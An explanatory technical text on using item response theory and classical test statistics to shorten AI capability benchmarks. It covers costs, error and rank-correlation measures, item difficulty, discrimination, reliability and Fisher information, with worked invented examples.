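# Shortening AI capability benchmarks with item response theory

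## What a shortened benchmark has to preserve

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model's result is usually the share it got right. Shortening a benchmark means running a new model on a small part of the set and using its answers to estimate its score on the whole set. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from human testing, can guide the choice of questions by estimating how hard each one is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Many benchmark questions add little information. For example, a question that every model gets right costs money to run but doesn't help distinguish between models.

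Psychometricians, who build and analyse human tests, call each question or task an item. An item can be anything from a multiple-choice question to a software bug that takes a model an hour to fix. The data they analyse is a response matrix, a table that here has one row per model and one column per item. In the invented example below, 1 means a right answer and 0 means a wrong one.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Score |
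|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

Real matrices are much wider and less tidy. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, lists one of 48 models by 12,257 items for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. For SWE-bench Verified, where systems repair real bugs from public code repositories, it lists a matrix of 134 rows by 500 columns. Each row is a model plus a scaffold, the software around the model that handles tools and recovers from errors, so any "ability" computed for a row belongs partly to the scaffold. Entries can also be blank, or fractions if a model had several tries. The matrix for LiveCodeBench, a growing set of programming-contest problems, is only 88.8% full because the older models were not tested on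 the newer problems.

Calibration models have answered every item in the full benchmark. Their answers are used to estimate the item statistics and choose the subset. A target model is a new model that answers only the subset. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls the calibration models "source models". Most of the problems a shortened benchmark can have arise in generalizing from the calibration models to the target.

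### What a full run costs

Even plain question-answering tests have always cost money to run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the cost of running one commercial model through HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests that Stanford released in 2022, ranged from $85 to $10,926.

Agent benchmarks cost more per item because the model acts over many steps, each of which needs at least one call to the model. One item can take dozens of steps, such as reading files, running commands and revising after a failure. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists June 2026 prices for one pass with each of three leading models. SWE-bench Verified cost $715 to $935 for its 500 items, and SWE-bench Multimodal cost $641 to $2,270 for its 517. A team tuning an agent pays this again after each change to the prompt or the scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*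 (2025), which ran agents on nine benchmarks, left Claude Opus 4.1 out of a web-browsing benchmark because the expected bill was about $20,000.

The cost of running a benchmark varies greatly between models, often with little difference in score. On *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which has 555 tasks in simulated business software, Claude Opus 5 cost $191 and GPT-5.6 Luna cost $4.77, but their scores were only two points apart. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score on its index of general capability, although they cost $3.26 and $7.63 per task, respectively. Benchmarks also take time to run. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) studied a data-analytics agent whose developers constantly rerun a 519-question benchmark that takes about three hours each time.

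Dropping items cuts these costs roughly in proportion but doesn't change the cost of each remaining item. Shi and colleagues reduce that per-item cost instead, by stopping a run once its outcome looks predictable. Shortening a benchmark also has an upfront cost, because the calibration models must first be run on every item. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the total for 242 such agent runs at about $46,000. A shortened benchmark saves money from the first new model if a public leaderboard already provides the matrix of calibration results, but otherwise it must be used on many models to break even.

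### Score, ranking and ability

When people say that a shortened benchmark keeps the "signal", they can mean at least three things, and a subset can keep one while losing another.

The simplest quantity to preserve is the full-benchmark score, the average over all the items. Defining it requires no theory, and anyone can check an estimate of it by running the full benchmark.

Leaderboard readers, though, often want only the ranking. Removing item 1 from the invented matrix changes the scores to 75%, 50%, 50% and 0%, which puts model D off by 20 points but leaves the order of the models unchanged. Similarly, a subset of unusually hard items can make every score much too low while preserving the ranking. Conversely, if ten models score within two points of each other, estimates that are all accurate to within a point can still put them in a very different order.

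An item response model assigns each AI model an ability, written θ, which is not in the matrix. The value of θ is set to make that AI model's pattern of right and wrong answers likely. B and C have the same score, but C earned part of its score on item 5, which the stronger models A and B both failed. An item response model that gives more weight to items that better separate strong models from weak ones would rank B above C.

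In *Position*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluation should aim to measure ability. Accuracy depends on which items are in the test, but ability does not if the IRT model holds, so two AI models that answered different items can still be placed on the same scale. However, in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) stress that ability estimates depend on the systems and problems used to produce them, and may change when either does. Running the full benchmark also reveals only a model's score, not its true ability, θ. For shortening a benchmark, ability is therefore best treated as an intermediate step. The evaluator estimates θ from a few answers, uses it to predict the model's score on the items it skipped, and can then test that prediction.

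### Measuring the loss

The usual measure of how well a shortened benchmark preserves scores is the mean absolute error (MAE). This is the absolute difference between a model's estimated score and its full-benchmark score, averaged over the target models and given in percentage points. If a model scores 70% on the full benchmark and its estimate is 67%, its absolute error is 3 points.

For rankings there are two common measures, and both equal 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Spearman's correlation, ρ, is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of scores. Without ties it simplifies to

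ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1)),

where m is the number of models and d is how many places a model moved. Kendall's tau works on pairs. Let C be the number of pairs that the subset puts in the same order as the full benchmark and D the number it reverses. Then

τ = (C − D) / (m(m − 1)/2),

again without ties; a variant, τ_b, corrects for them. Ndzomga prefers tau for its direct reading: (τ + 1)/2 is the chance that a randomly picked pair of models comes out in the right order.

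Suppose a subset swaps two neighbours among five models. One of the ten pairs flips, so τ = 0.8, while ρ = 0.9. If instead the best model drops to last place and the others each move up one, four pairs flip and τ is 0.2, but ρ falls to 0 because it squares d, the change in rank, which gives one large drop a heavy weight. In practice ρ tends to be higher than τ, so a paper that reports only ρ can make its subset seem to preserve pairwise order better than it does.

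In She and Lin's results, two methods ranked almost equally well but differed widely in score error. One method skips questions whose outcome had been stable in recent runs and fills in the old result. In the setting that ran the fewest questions, it ran 20.3% of them and missed the true score by 7.36 points on average. A plain random sample of about the same size missed by 2.94 points. The ρ for ranking was 0.905 for the reused results and 0.911 for the random sample. The random sample's tau was 0.751, which means it put about one pair in eight in the wrong order.

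Another weakness of rank correlations is that they depend on how spread out the models' scores are. In a pool that runs from 20% to 90% accuracy, nearly any subset of tasks will produce a high ρ. On *CRM-Agent-Bench*, eleven tasks out of 555 separate second place from eighth, so a high ρ would be much harder to get.

### The random sample as the rival

Anyone can shorten a benchmark without item response theory by drawing n items at random and reporting the share that the model gets right. This method needs no calibration models, does not depend on the target model resembling earlier ones, and has a typical error that is known in advance.

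Say the model would get a share p of the whole benchmark right. A randomly drawn item then scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The variance of that one score is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Over n independent draws the variances add, and taking the average divides the total by n², leaving p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

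For a model with 70% accuracy, the standard error on a random sample of 100 items is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 percentage points. Roughly 95% of such samples give a score within 9 points of the true one. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, halving it takes four times as many items.

Two adjustments help when comparing this figure with published ones. First, papers mostly report mean absolute error, which is about 0.8 times the standard error when errors follow a bell curve, so 4.6 becomes 3.7. Second, when the sample is a large part of the benchmark, the error is smaller than the formula gives, because only the items not drawn are still uncertain. The standard error is then multiplied by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the number of items in the full benchmark and n the number in the sample. For 100 items out of 519, the two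 adjustments together predict a mean absolute error of 3.3 points at 70% accuracy and 2.9 at 80%. The 2.94 points that She and Lin measured fall within that range.

Comparing two models is harder than scoring one because both scores have sampling error. Suppose two models score around 70%, and one is really 2 points better. If each answers its own random sample of 100 items, the variances of their scores add, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.21/100 + 0.21/100), or about 6.5 points.

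Giving both models the same 100 items reduces the standard error of the difference between their scores. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each item gives 0 wherever they agree, so only disagreements contribute to the difference. If the models disagree on 20% of items and their accuracies differ by 2 points, the variance per item is 0.20 − 0.02², and the standard error is about 4.5 points. The reduction comes entirely from the models tending to succeed and fail on the same items. If two models at 70% accuracy made unrelated errors, they would disagree on 42% of items, and the standard error would rise back to 6.5 points.

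Even with a standard error of 4.5 points, a 2-point gap between two models is less than half a standard error. The better model scores higher in about 63% of such samples, the two tie in about 8%, and the worse model scores higher in the other 29%. For the gap to be twice its standard error, the sample would need about 2,000 items drawn from a much larger benchmark.

| Items drawn | One model's score: standard error | One model's score: mean absolute error | Difference, same items | Difference, separate items |
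|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 200 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 400 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

*Errors in percentage points, for models at about 70% accuracy that disagree on 20% of items, with a full benchmark much larger than the sample.*

The same arithmetic applies to a full benchmark if its items are treated as a sample of all the tasks its builders might have written. With 555 tasks, a score of 82% has a standard error of 1.6 points. Some of the order at the top of *CRM-Agent-Bench* may well be due to which tasks happened to be chosen, and a subset loses nothing of value if it fails to reproduce that part of the ranking.

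These are the numbers that a cleverly chosen subset has to improve on, and Zhang and colleagues found random samples surprisingly hard to beat.

### From human exams to language models

Exam designers faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Zhuang and colleagues trace the study of it to the psychometrician Frederic Lord's work of 1952, and the standard form of item response theory to a 1968 book by Lord and others. In the same year, Allan Birnbaum contributed a way to estimate test-takers' abilities and item properties together when neither are known. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe a procedure that starts with a rough guess at each test-taker's ability, such as the number of right answers, and uses it to estimate the item properties. It then uses those properties to re-estimate the abilities, and repeats both steps until the fit is good enough. This work led to computerised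 exams, including adaptive tests that select each question based on the answers so far.

In 2016 John Lalor and colleagues fitted item response models to crowd workers' answers on language tasks, which let them place a language system on a scale of human ability. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo treated video games from collections such as the Atari 2600 games as the items and game-playing programs as the test-takers. In 2021 Pedro Rodriguez and colleagues applied item response theory to the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Ndzomga credits them with showing that the resulting rankings were more stable than rankings from average accuracy. Shortening benchmarks became the main appeal of item response theory once large language models made full runs expensive, and tinyBenchmarks (2024) cut MMLU, a knowledge test of some 14,000 questions, to 100.

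A large human exam has a modest number of questions and many thousands of test-takers, so each question's statistics are based on many thousands of answers. AI benchmarks have far fewer test-takers. MMLU-Pro's matrix, for example, has 48 rows, one per model.

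## Classical item statistics: difficulty, discrimination and reliability

Classical test theory, which psychometricians began developing in the early 20th century, describes items with averages and correlations computed directly from the response matrix. It has no ability scale and requires no model fitting, so an evaluator with only a few dozen calibration models can calculate its statistics in a spreadsheet.

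### Proportion correct and variance

The proportion correct is the share of models that get item i right:

p_i = (number of models that pass item i) / m,

where m is the number of models. The item's difficulty is 1 − p_i. Names vary between papers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) uses "item difficulty index" for p_i itself, although a higher value means an easier item. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) has the clearer term "item facility".

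If a share p_i of models pass item i, the variance of their right-or-wrong scores is p_i(1 − p_i). It peaks at 0.25 when half the models pass and falls to zero when all pass or all fail. The variance is also proportional to the number of pairs of models the item separates. If k of m models pass, the item separates k(m − k) pairs, which equals m²p_i(1 − p_i). With 48 models there are 1,128 pairs. An item that half the models pass separates 576 of them, and an item that only one model passes separates 47.

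Every model gets the same result on an item with zero variance, so dropping the item can't change the ranking. Suppose every model passes a of the N items and every model fails another b. A model that gets c of the remaining items right scores (a + c)/N on the full benchmark and c/(N − a − b) on the shortened one. Both scores rise with c, so the order and the ties stay the same. An evaluator who knows a and b can convert the short score back exactly.

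This guarantee covers only the models that agreed. A target model may fail an item that every calibration model passed, and the conversion will then wrongly count that item as correct. Dropping these items also tends to shorten a benchmark only modestly. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers to 20,986 items and dropped 1,685 (8%) because every text-generating model gave the same answer. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports that only 22 of 1,000 MMLU-Pro items had zero variance across 72 models.

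### Discrimination

Variance shows how many pairs an item separates, but not whether the stronger model in each pair is the one that passes. The simplest check compares the best and worst models:

upper-minus-lower index = p_i among the top 27% of models − p_i among the bottom 27%,

with models sorted by total score. It runs from −1 to 1. According to the University of Minnesota's *Item Analysis Report*, the index began as a stand-in for correlations, which were hard to calculate before computers were widely available. It wastes data that AI evaluators can't spare. With 48 models, each group has 13 members, so one changed answer moves the index by about 0.08, and the 22 models in the middle don't count at all.

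The item-rest correlation uses every model. It is the ordinary correlation between success on item i and the rest score, meaning the number of other items the model gets right. For right-or-wrong items it simplifies to

r_i = ((M_pass − M_fail) / s) × √(p_i(1 − p_i)),

where M_pass and M_fail are the average rest scores of the models that pass and fail the item, and s is the standard deviation of all the rest scores. The sign depends only on which group has the higher average. Some authors use the total score instead, which flatters the item because its own point is part of the total. If every answer on a five-item test were a coin flip, each item would still correlate at about 0.45 with the total, but at about zero with the rest.

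Discrimination isn't independent of difficulty. An item discriminates poorly, as the University of Washington's *Item Analysis* explains, if nearly everyone gets it right, or if it is so hard that nearly everyone fails or guesses. Guessing also moves the best proportion correct above one half, to slightly more than midway between the chance score and a perfect one. For a four-option question, midway is 62.5%. The averages in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* fit this advice:

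| Proportion correct | MMLU items | Mean item-rest correlation | MMLU-Pro items | Mean item-rest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 and above | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

*The MMLU figures come from 66 older models and the MMLU-Pro figures from 72 newer ones. The 22 items with zero variance are left out.*

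On both benchmarks, the hardest items barely discriminate on average, so a filter on item-rest correlation will remove many hard items along with the faulty ones.

### How one bad item affects the others

In this invented example, six models answer five items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
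| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Model E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Model F | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Every model passes item 1, so its item-rest correlation is undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero. Item 4 looks bad because the models that pass it average 1.67 on the other items, while those that fail it average 3.33. Its item-rest correlation is −0.87.

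Item 4 also makes item 2 look bad. It counts toward item 2's rest score, and D, E and F, the models that fail item 2, each get a point from it. So those models have a mean rest score of 2.67, against 2.33 for the models that pass item 2, and item 2's correlation is −0.33.

| | Proportion correct | Item-rest correlation, all five items | Item-rest correlation without item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1.00 | undefined | undefined |
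| Item 2 | 0.50 | −0.33 | 0.58 |
| Item 3 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Item 4 | 0.50 | −0.87 | removed |
| Item 5 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Removing item 4 gives item 2 the highest correlation and splits the four-way tie into two pairs, with B and C on three right answers and D and E on two. Deleting both negative items at once would have removed item 2, the only item that sensibly separates those pairs, and left all four tied.

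The safe procedure is to remove the worst item and recompute every statistic before deciding about the next one. On a benchmark with thousands of items, a single bad item hardly changes a model's rest score, but a large batch of them can change it noticeably, for example when the benchmark contains errors copied from an older dataset.

Even here, the evidence against item 4 is weak. Every model passes exactly one of items 2 and 4, so those two columns alone can't show which item is at fault. The evidence is that only A passes item 3 and only F fails item 5. A negative correlation can come from a wrong answer key or from a sound item that tests a different skill, so Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* recommends inspecting such items before deleting them. The same chapter warns that deleting enough items can make almost any data fit a measurement model, even pure noise. One safeguard is to recompute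 the correlations on models whose results weren't used to choose the deletions.

### Reliability and test length

Item statistics describe one question at a time, while reliability describes the whole test. Classical test theory treats a model's observed score X as a true score T plus an error E. The true score, as Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, explain it, is the average score over many hypothetical repetitions of the test. In the traditional version, each repetition uses a parallel form, a different set of items built to the same specification. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variances add up, and reliability is the true part's share:

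R = var(T) / var(X) = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E)).

Reliability is also the correlation between the models' scores on two parallel forms. If it is 1, a second form would reproduce the differences between models exactly.

The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts how reliability changes with length. If K is the new length divided by the old one, then

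R_new = K·R / (1 + (K − 1)·R).

By the same reasoning as for the standard error of a random sample, averaging over more items reduces the error variance in inverse proportion to the number of items. It doesn't change the variance of the true scores, so for a reliability R, the ratio R/(1 − R) is proportional to the number of items. A 1,000-item benchmark with a reliability of 0.99 has a ratio of 99. Cutting it to 100 comparable items lowers the ratio to 9.9 and the reliability to 9.9/10.9, or about 0.91. Keeping a reliability of 0.95 would take about 192 items.

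| Reliability on 1,000 items | 200 items | 100 items | 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

Small differences in the full benchmark's reliability become large ones after shortening. The first row is plausible, though. In a simulation in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a single answer had a reliability of about 0.09, and the formula gives 0.91 for 100 such answers.

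These figures are correlations with another test of the same length. Papers on shortened benchmarks usually report the correlation with the full benchmark, which is higher, partly because the subset's items also count towards the full score. Under the same assumptions, the correlation with the full benchmark is √(R_new/R), or about 0.96 for the 100 items in the first row.

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that the short test is a scaled-down copy of the long one. Lee and Harris note that Spearman and Brown's original case, two halves of one test, required the halves to be parallel, with equal means and variances. The errors on different items must also be unrelated, so ten questions about the same passage may add less reliability than ten unrelated questions. A random sample of items is, on average, a scaled-down copy of the full test. A selected subset deliberately is not, and if the selection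 works, it should be more reliable than the formula predicts. The formula therefore gives evaluators a baseline for reliability, much as the standard error of a random sample does for scores.

To estimate reliability from a single run of the benchmark, evaluators often use Cronbach's alpha. For M items it is

α = (M / (M − 1)) × (1 − Σp_i(1 − p_i) / var(X)),

where X is the number of right answers. Alpha is high when items tend to rise and fall together, because the variance of the total then far exceeds the sum of the item variances. In the six-model example, alpha is −1.67 with all five items, a sign that something is badly wrong, and 0.57 without item 4. A high alpha doesn't show what the items have in common. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a benchmark with an alpha of 0.95 might be reliably measuring contamination, meaning that some models saw the items in training.

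### Near-duplicate items

Faulty items tend to have low correlations with the rest score, but keeping only the items with the highest correlations can favor redundant ones. An item's near-duplicates are part of its rest score, so they raise its correlation without making it more informative.

If we add two exact copies of item 3, which only A passes, to the example without item 4, item 3's correlation rises from 0.40 to 0.84. The copies have the same correlation, while item 2's falls from 0.58 to 0.53. Selecting the three items with the highest correlations now keeps only item 3 and its two copies. The resulting test has an alpha of exactly 1, but it can only distinguish A from the other five models.

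Near-duplicates in real benchmarks can be hard to spot from their wording. One task in bAbI, an older set of reasoning puzzles, asks which animal a character is afraid of, given a few facts about species. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* grouped the items by how models' successes on them varied together, and the groups largely followed the correct answer. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, which contained no other items. Models apparently differed partly in which animal they tended to name, so puzzles with different facts but the same answer behaved like copies of each other.

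*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) removes duplicate questions and those with identical response patterns before analysis. *MetaEval* (Wang, Wu and colleagues) clusters similar items and keeps one from each cluster.

### Dependence on the models tested

All these statistics depend on the calibration models as well as the items. If the example had included only models B, C, D and E, items 1, 3 and 5 would have had zero variance. If item 4 had also been removed, item 2 would have been the only item that separated the models, but its item-rest correlation would have been undefined because all four models would have had the same rest score.

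Reliability changes just as much. Suppose the scores on 100 items have an error with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Across a wide mix of models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, reliability is 225/(225 + 22), or 0.91. With the same items and the same size of error, it is only 4/(4 + 22), or 0.15, among leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. Lee and Harris likewise describe reliability coefficients as sensitive to the group tested, but say the standard error of measurement (the standard deviation of the error) is relatively insensitive to it. The standard error is more useful for a leaderboard whose top models have similar scores.

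Replacing people with AI models is an extreme change of test-takers. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) computed item-rest correlations for reading-comprehension questions from language models' answers and compared them with how well the same questions discriminated among human students. Among questions for the same language level, the rank correlation was only 0.231.

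Smaller changes to the set of models affect item statistics less. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* tested this on 1,000 MMLU-Pro items by repeatedly drawing 72 models, with replacement, from a pool of 122. On average, the new estimates correlated with the originals at 0.99 for proportion correct and 0.97 for item-rest correlation. Leaving out all 27 Qwen models, the largest group from one developer, also made little difference.

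That is good evidence that the overall ordering of items doesn't depend on a few models. It is weaker evidence for decisions about single items, because the item-rest correlation had an average standard error of 0.07. An item measured at 0.2, the cutoff that Land and Bikel used when choosing items to set their ability scale, could easily come out at 0.1 or 0.3 with a different draw of models. All the draws also came from the same pool, so we can't tell from them what would happen with models stronger than any in it.

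Item response theory is meant to remove this dependence by estimating each item's properties relative to the abilities of the models that answered it. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* calls this an important advantage over the classical statistics.

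## Item response models and the information in an item

An item response model is a formula for the probability that an AI model passes an item. Its inputs are the AI model's ability θ and a few properties of the item, such as its difficulty. Unlike proportion correct, the formula separates an item's difficulty from the abilities of the AI models that answered it.

### Difficulty and discrimination

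The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each item a difficulty b and nothing else:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

An AI model whose ability equals an item's difficulty, b, passes the item half the time. A model one unit above b passes 73% of the time, and a model one unit below passes 27% of the time. If an item has b = 1, the proportion correct will be about 0.27 in a group of AI models at θ = 0 and about 0.73 in a group at θ = 2, even though the item's difficulty is 1 for both groups.

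Written as log-odds, the formula becomes ln(P/(1 − P)) = θ − b, which is easier to work with. If two AI models answer the same item, their log-odds of passing differ by θ₁ − θ₂, because b cancels. So if one model's ability is one unit higher than another's, its odds of passing any given item are about 2.7 times as high. If the Rasch model fits, an evaluator can therefore compare AI models that have answered different items.

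The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) adds a discrimination a:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The curve's slope at θ = b is a/4. With a = 2, an AI model one unit above b has an 88% chance of passing, and one that is one unit below has a 12% chance. With a = 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%. Under the 2PL, the curves of different items can cross, so which of two items is harder can depend on the AI model's ability. But the abler of two AI models has the higher predicted probability of passing every item, as Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*.

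Notation differs between papers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) multiplies a by 1.702, so a discrimination of 1 in its formula equals 1.702 here. Other papers write the exponent as aθ − b, where b is not a position on the ability scale.

### Guessing and items that strong models miss

The 2PL curve falls to zero for weak models, but a model that picks at random among four options still passes a quarter of the time. Language models nearly always give some answer, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes, so this matters for any multiple-choice benchmark. The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a lower asymptote c, the level at which the curve flattens out on the left:

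P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

With c = 0.25, an AI model at θ = b passes 62.5% of the time instead of 50%.

The four-parameter model (4PL) also lets the curve level off below 1 on the right, at an upper asymptote d:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

In human testing, the gap between d and 1 represents carelessness. Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, tested the effect of adding d on four data sets. It improved the fit on only two and hardly changed the students' ability estimates. With AI models, a low d can also indicate an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key.

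Zhou, Huang and colleagues (*Lost in Benchmarks?*, 2025) fitted a 4PL to the answers of 12 AI models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. They found low values of d on two science benchmarks, TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond, and suspect that vague or flawed questions are the cause. But when nearly all 12 models fail an item, a high b explains the failures about as well as a low d. The three benchmarks with the highest average b also had the three lowest average values of d, so some of these items may be hard rather than flawed.

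Adding parameters also makes the others harder to estimate. Wainer (1981), in *Some Standard Errors in Item Response Theory IRT*, showed that estimating c can make estimates of b much less accurate. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, compared all four versions on eight safety benchmarks, with about 170 AI models for each. They used AIC and BIC, which reward fit and penalize each parameter. The penalty per parameter is 2 for AIC and the logarithm of the number of AI models, here about 5, for BIC.

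The 2PL had a better AIC than the 3PL on seven benchmarks and a better AIC than the 4PL on all eight. The estimated discriminations within each benchmark varied about tenfold, and a statistical test rejected equal discriminations on all eight. The Rasch model nevertheless had the best BIC on seven. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of BIC's penalty for extra parameters and use the 2PL. Their tests are good evidence that discriminations differ, but weaker evidence that 170 AI models are enough to estimate each item's discrimination.

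### An arbitrary zero and unit

Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged, so no data can reveal where zero belongs. The 2PL also leaves the unit open. For any shift m and any positive scale factor s, the replacements

θ → (θ − m)/s, b → (b − m)/s, a → s·a

keep a(θ − b) the same, and with it every predicted probability. Evaluators therefore settle the scale by convention, often by giving the calibration models' abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 3 then means three standard deviations above the average calibration model. It doesn't mean "three times as able" as a model at 1, and it isn't comparable with a 3 from another paper that used other models. In the Rasch model above, fixing a at 1 already sets the unit, so only the zero is open.

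### More than one ability

A single θ can't describe an AI model that is strong at mathematics and weak at coding. The multidimensional version gives each AI model K abilities and each item K discriminations:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + … + a_Kθ_K − b))).

Suppose model A has abilities of 2 in mathematics and 0 in coding, and model B has the reverse. One item has discriminations of 1.5 for mathematics and 0.2 for coding, a second item has these values swapped, and both have b = 1.7. A passes the first item 79% of the time and the second 21%, while B passes the first 21% of the time and the second 79%, a reversal that no one-dimensional 2PL can produce.

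Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted item response models with one to four dimensions to 134 AI models' answers on 5,055 safety items, and tested each version on AI models left out of the fitting. Adding a second dimension improved the log-likelihood by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. The four-dimensional version had about 25,000 parameters for 134 rows of answers, one row per AI model.

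### Fisher information

Fisher information, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, measures how much an answer narrows the estimate of θ. Let x be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The log-likelihood of one answer is

ℓ = x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P).

For the 2PL, P changes with ability at the rate dP/dθ = aP(1 − P). The chain rule then gives

dℓ/dθ = a(x − P).

This is the pull of the answer on the ability estimate, upward after a pass and downward after a failure. A pass that was 99% likely pulls with a force of only 0.01a. At the true ability the pulls average zero, and their variance is the Fisher information. Since x has variance P(1 − P),

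I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

The expression resembles the classical item variance, but P is the pass probability at one ability instead of the pass rate across all calibration models. The information peaks at a²/4, when θ = b and P = ½.

If the answers are independent given ability, their log-likelihoods add up, and so does their information. The standard error of the estimated ability is then approximately

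SE(θ) = 1 / √(total information).

Sixteen items that carry 0.25 units each give a total of 4 and a standard error of 0.5.

### Why discrimination alone is the wrong criterion

An AI model at θ = 3 passes an item with a = 2 and b = 0 with probability 0.9975, so the item's information is 4 × 0.9975 × 0.0025, or about 0.01. For the same model, an item with a = 1 and b = 3 has information 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, about 25 times as much, even though its discrimination is half as large. To reach a standard error of 0.5, the evaluator would need 16 items of the second kind or about 400 of the first.

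| Ability θ | a = 2, b = 0 | a = 4, b = 0 | a = 1, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.001 | below 0.0001 | 0.20 |

*Fisher information of three invented items.*

Doubling the easy item's discrimination from 2 to 4 cuts its information at θ = 3 by a factor of 100, because a steeper curve is flatter away from its middle. When an item's difficulty is three units from the model's ability, its information is highest at a discrimination of about 0.8, and is still only 0.05.

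A subset of 50 items with a = 2 and b = 0 would measure average models well, with a standard error of 0.14 at θ = 0. A model at θ = 3 would get all 50 right about 88% of the time. That score would show that the model was strong, but wouldn't distinguish it from a model at θ = 5. Fifty items with a = 1 and b = 3 give a standard error of 0.28 at θ = 3, and 0.67 at θ = 0. An evaluator pruning a benchmark therefore has to start with the range of abilities they want to tell apart, then consider each item's discrimination and difficulty together.

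Guessing lowers the information further, because a pass may be luck. Under the 3PL,

I(θ) = a²(P − c)²(1 − P) / ((1 − c)²P).

With c = 0.25 and a = 1, the item's information is 0.15 at θ = b, compared with 0.25 without guessing. Two units below b, it is 0.03 instead of 0.10.

Real benchmarks can resemble the example. In Zhou and colleagues' data, item difficulties rarely exceeded 1, while the strongest AI models had abilities above 3. When they picked the 1,000 items with the highest discrimination, the strong models' scores had zero variance to four decimal places. Picking items by Fisher information separated the strong models, and the resulting order agreed with a ranking from human preferences at a Kendall's tau of 0.90, compared with 0.24 when they used all the items.

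The failure of discrimination is the more convincing half of that result. The tau values measure agreement with a ranking of seven models, so 0.90 means that one pair out of 21 is reversed. The same models also supplied the data for the item parameters. Human preference is also a different target from the full-benchmark score.

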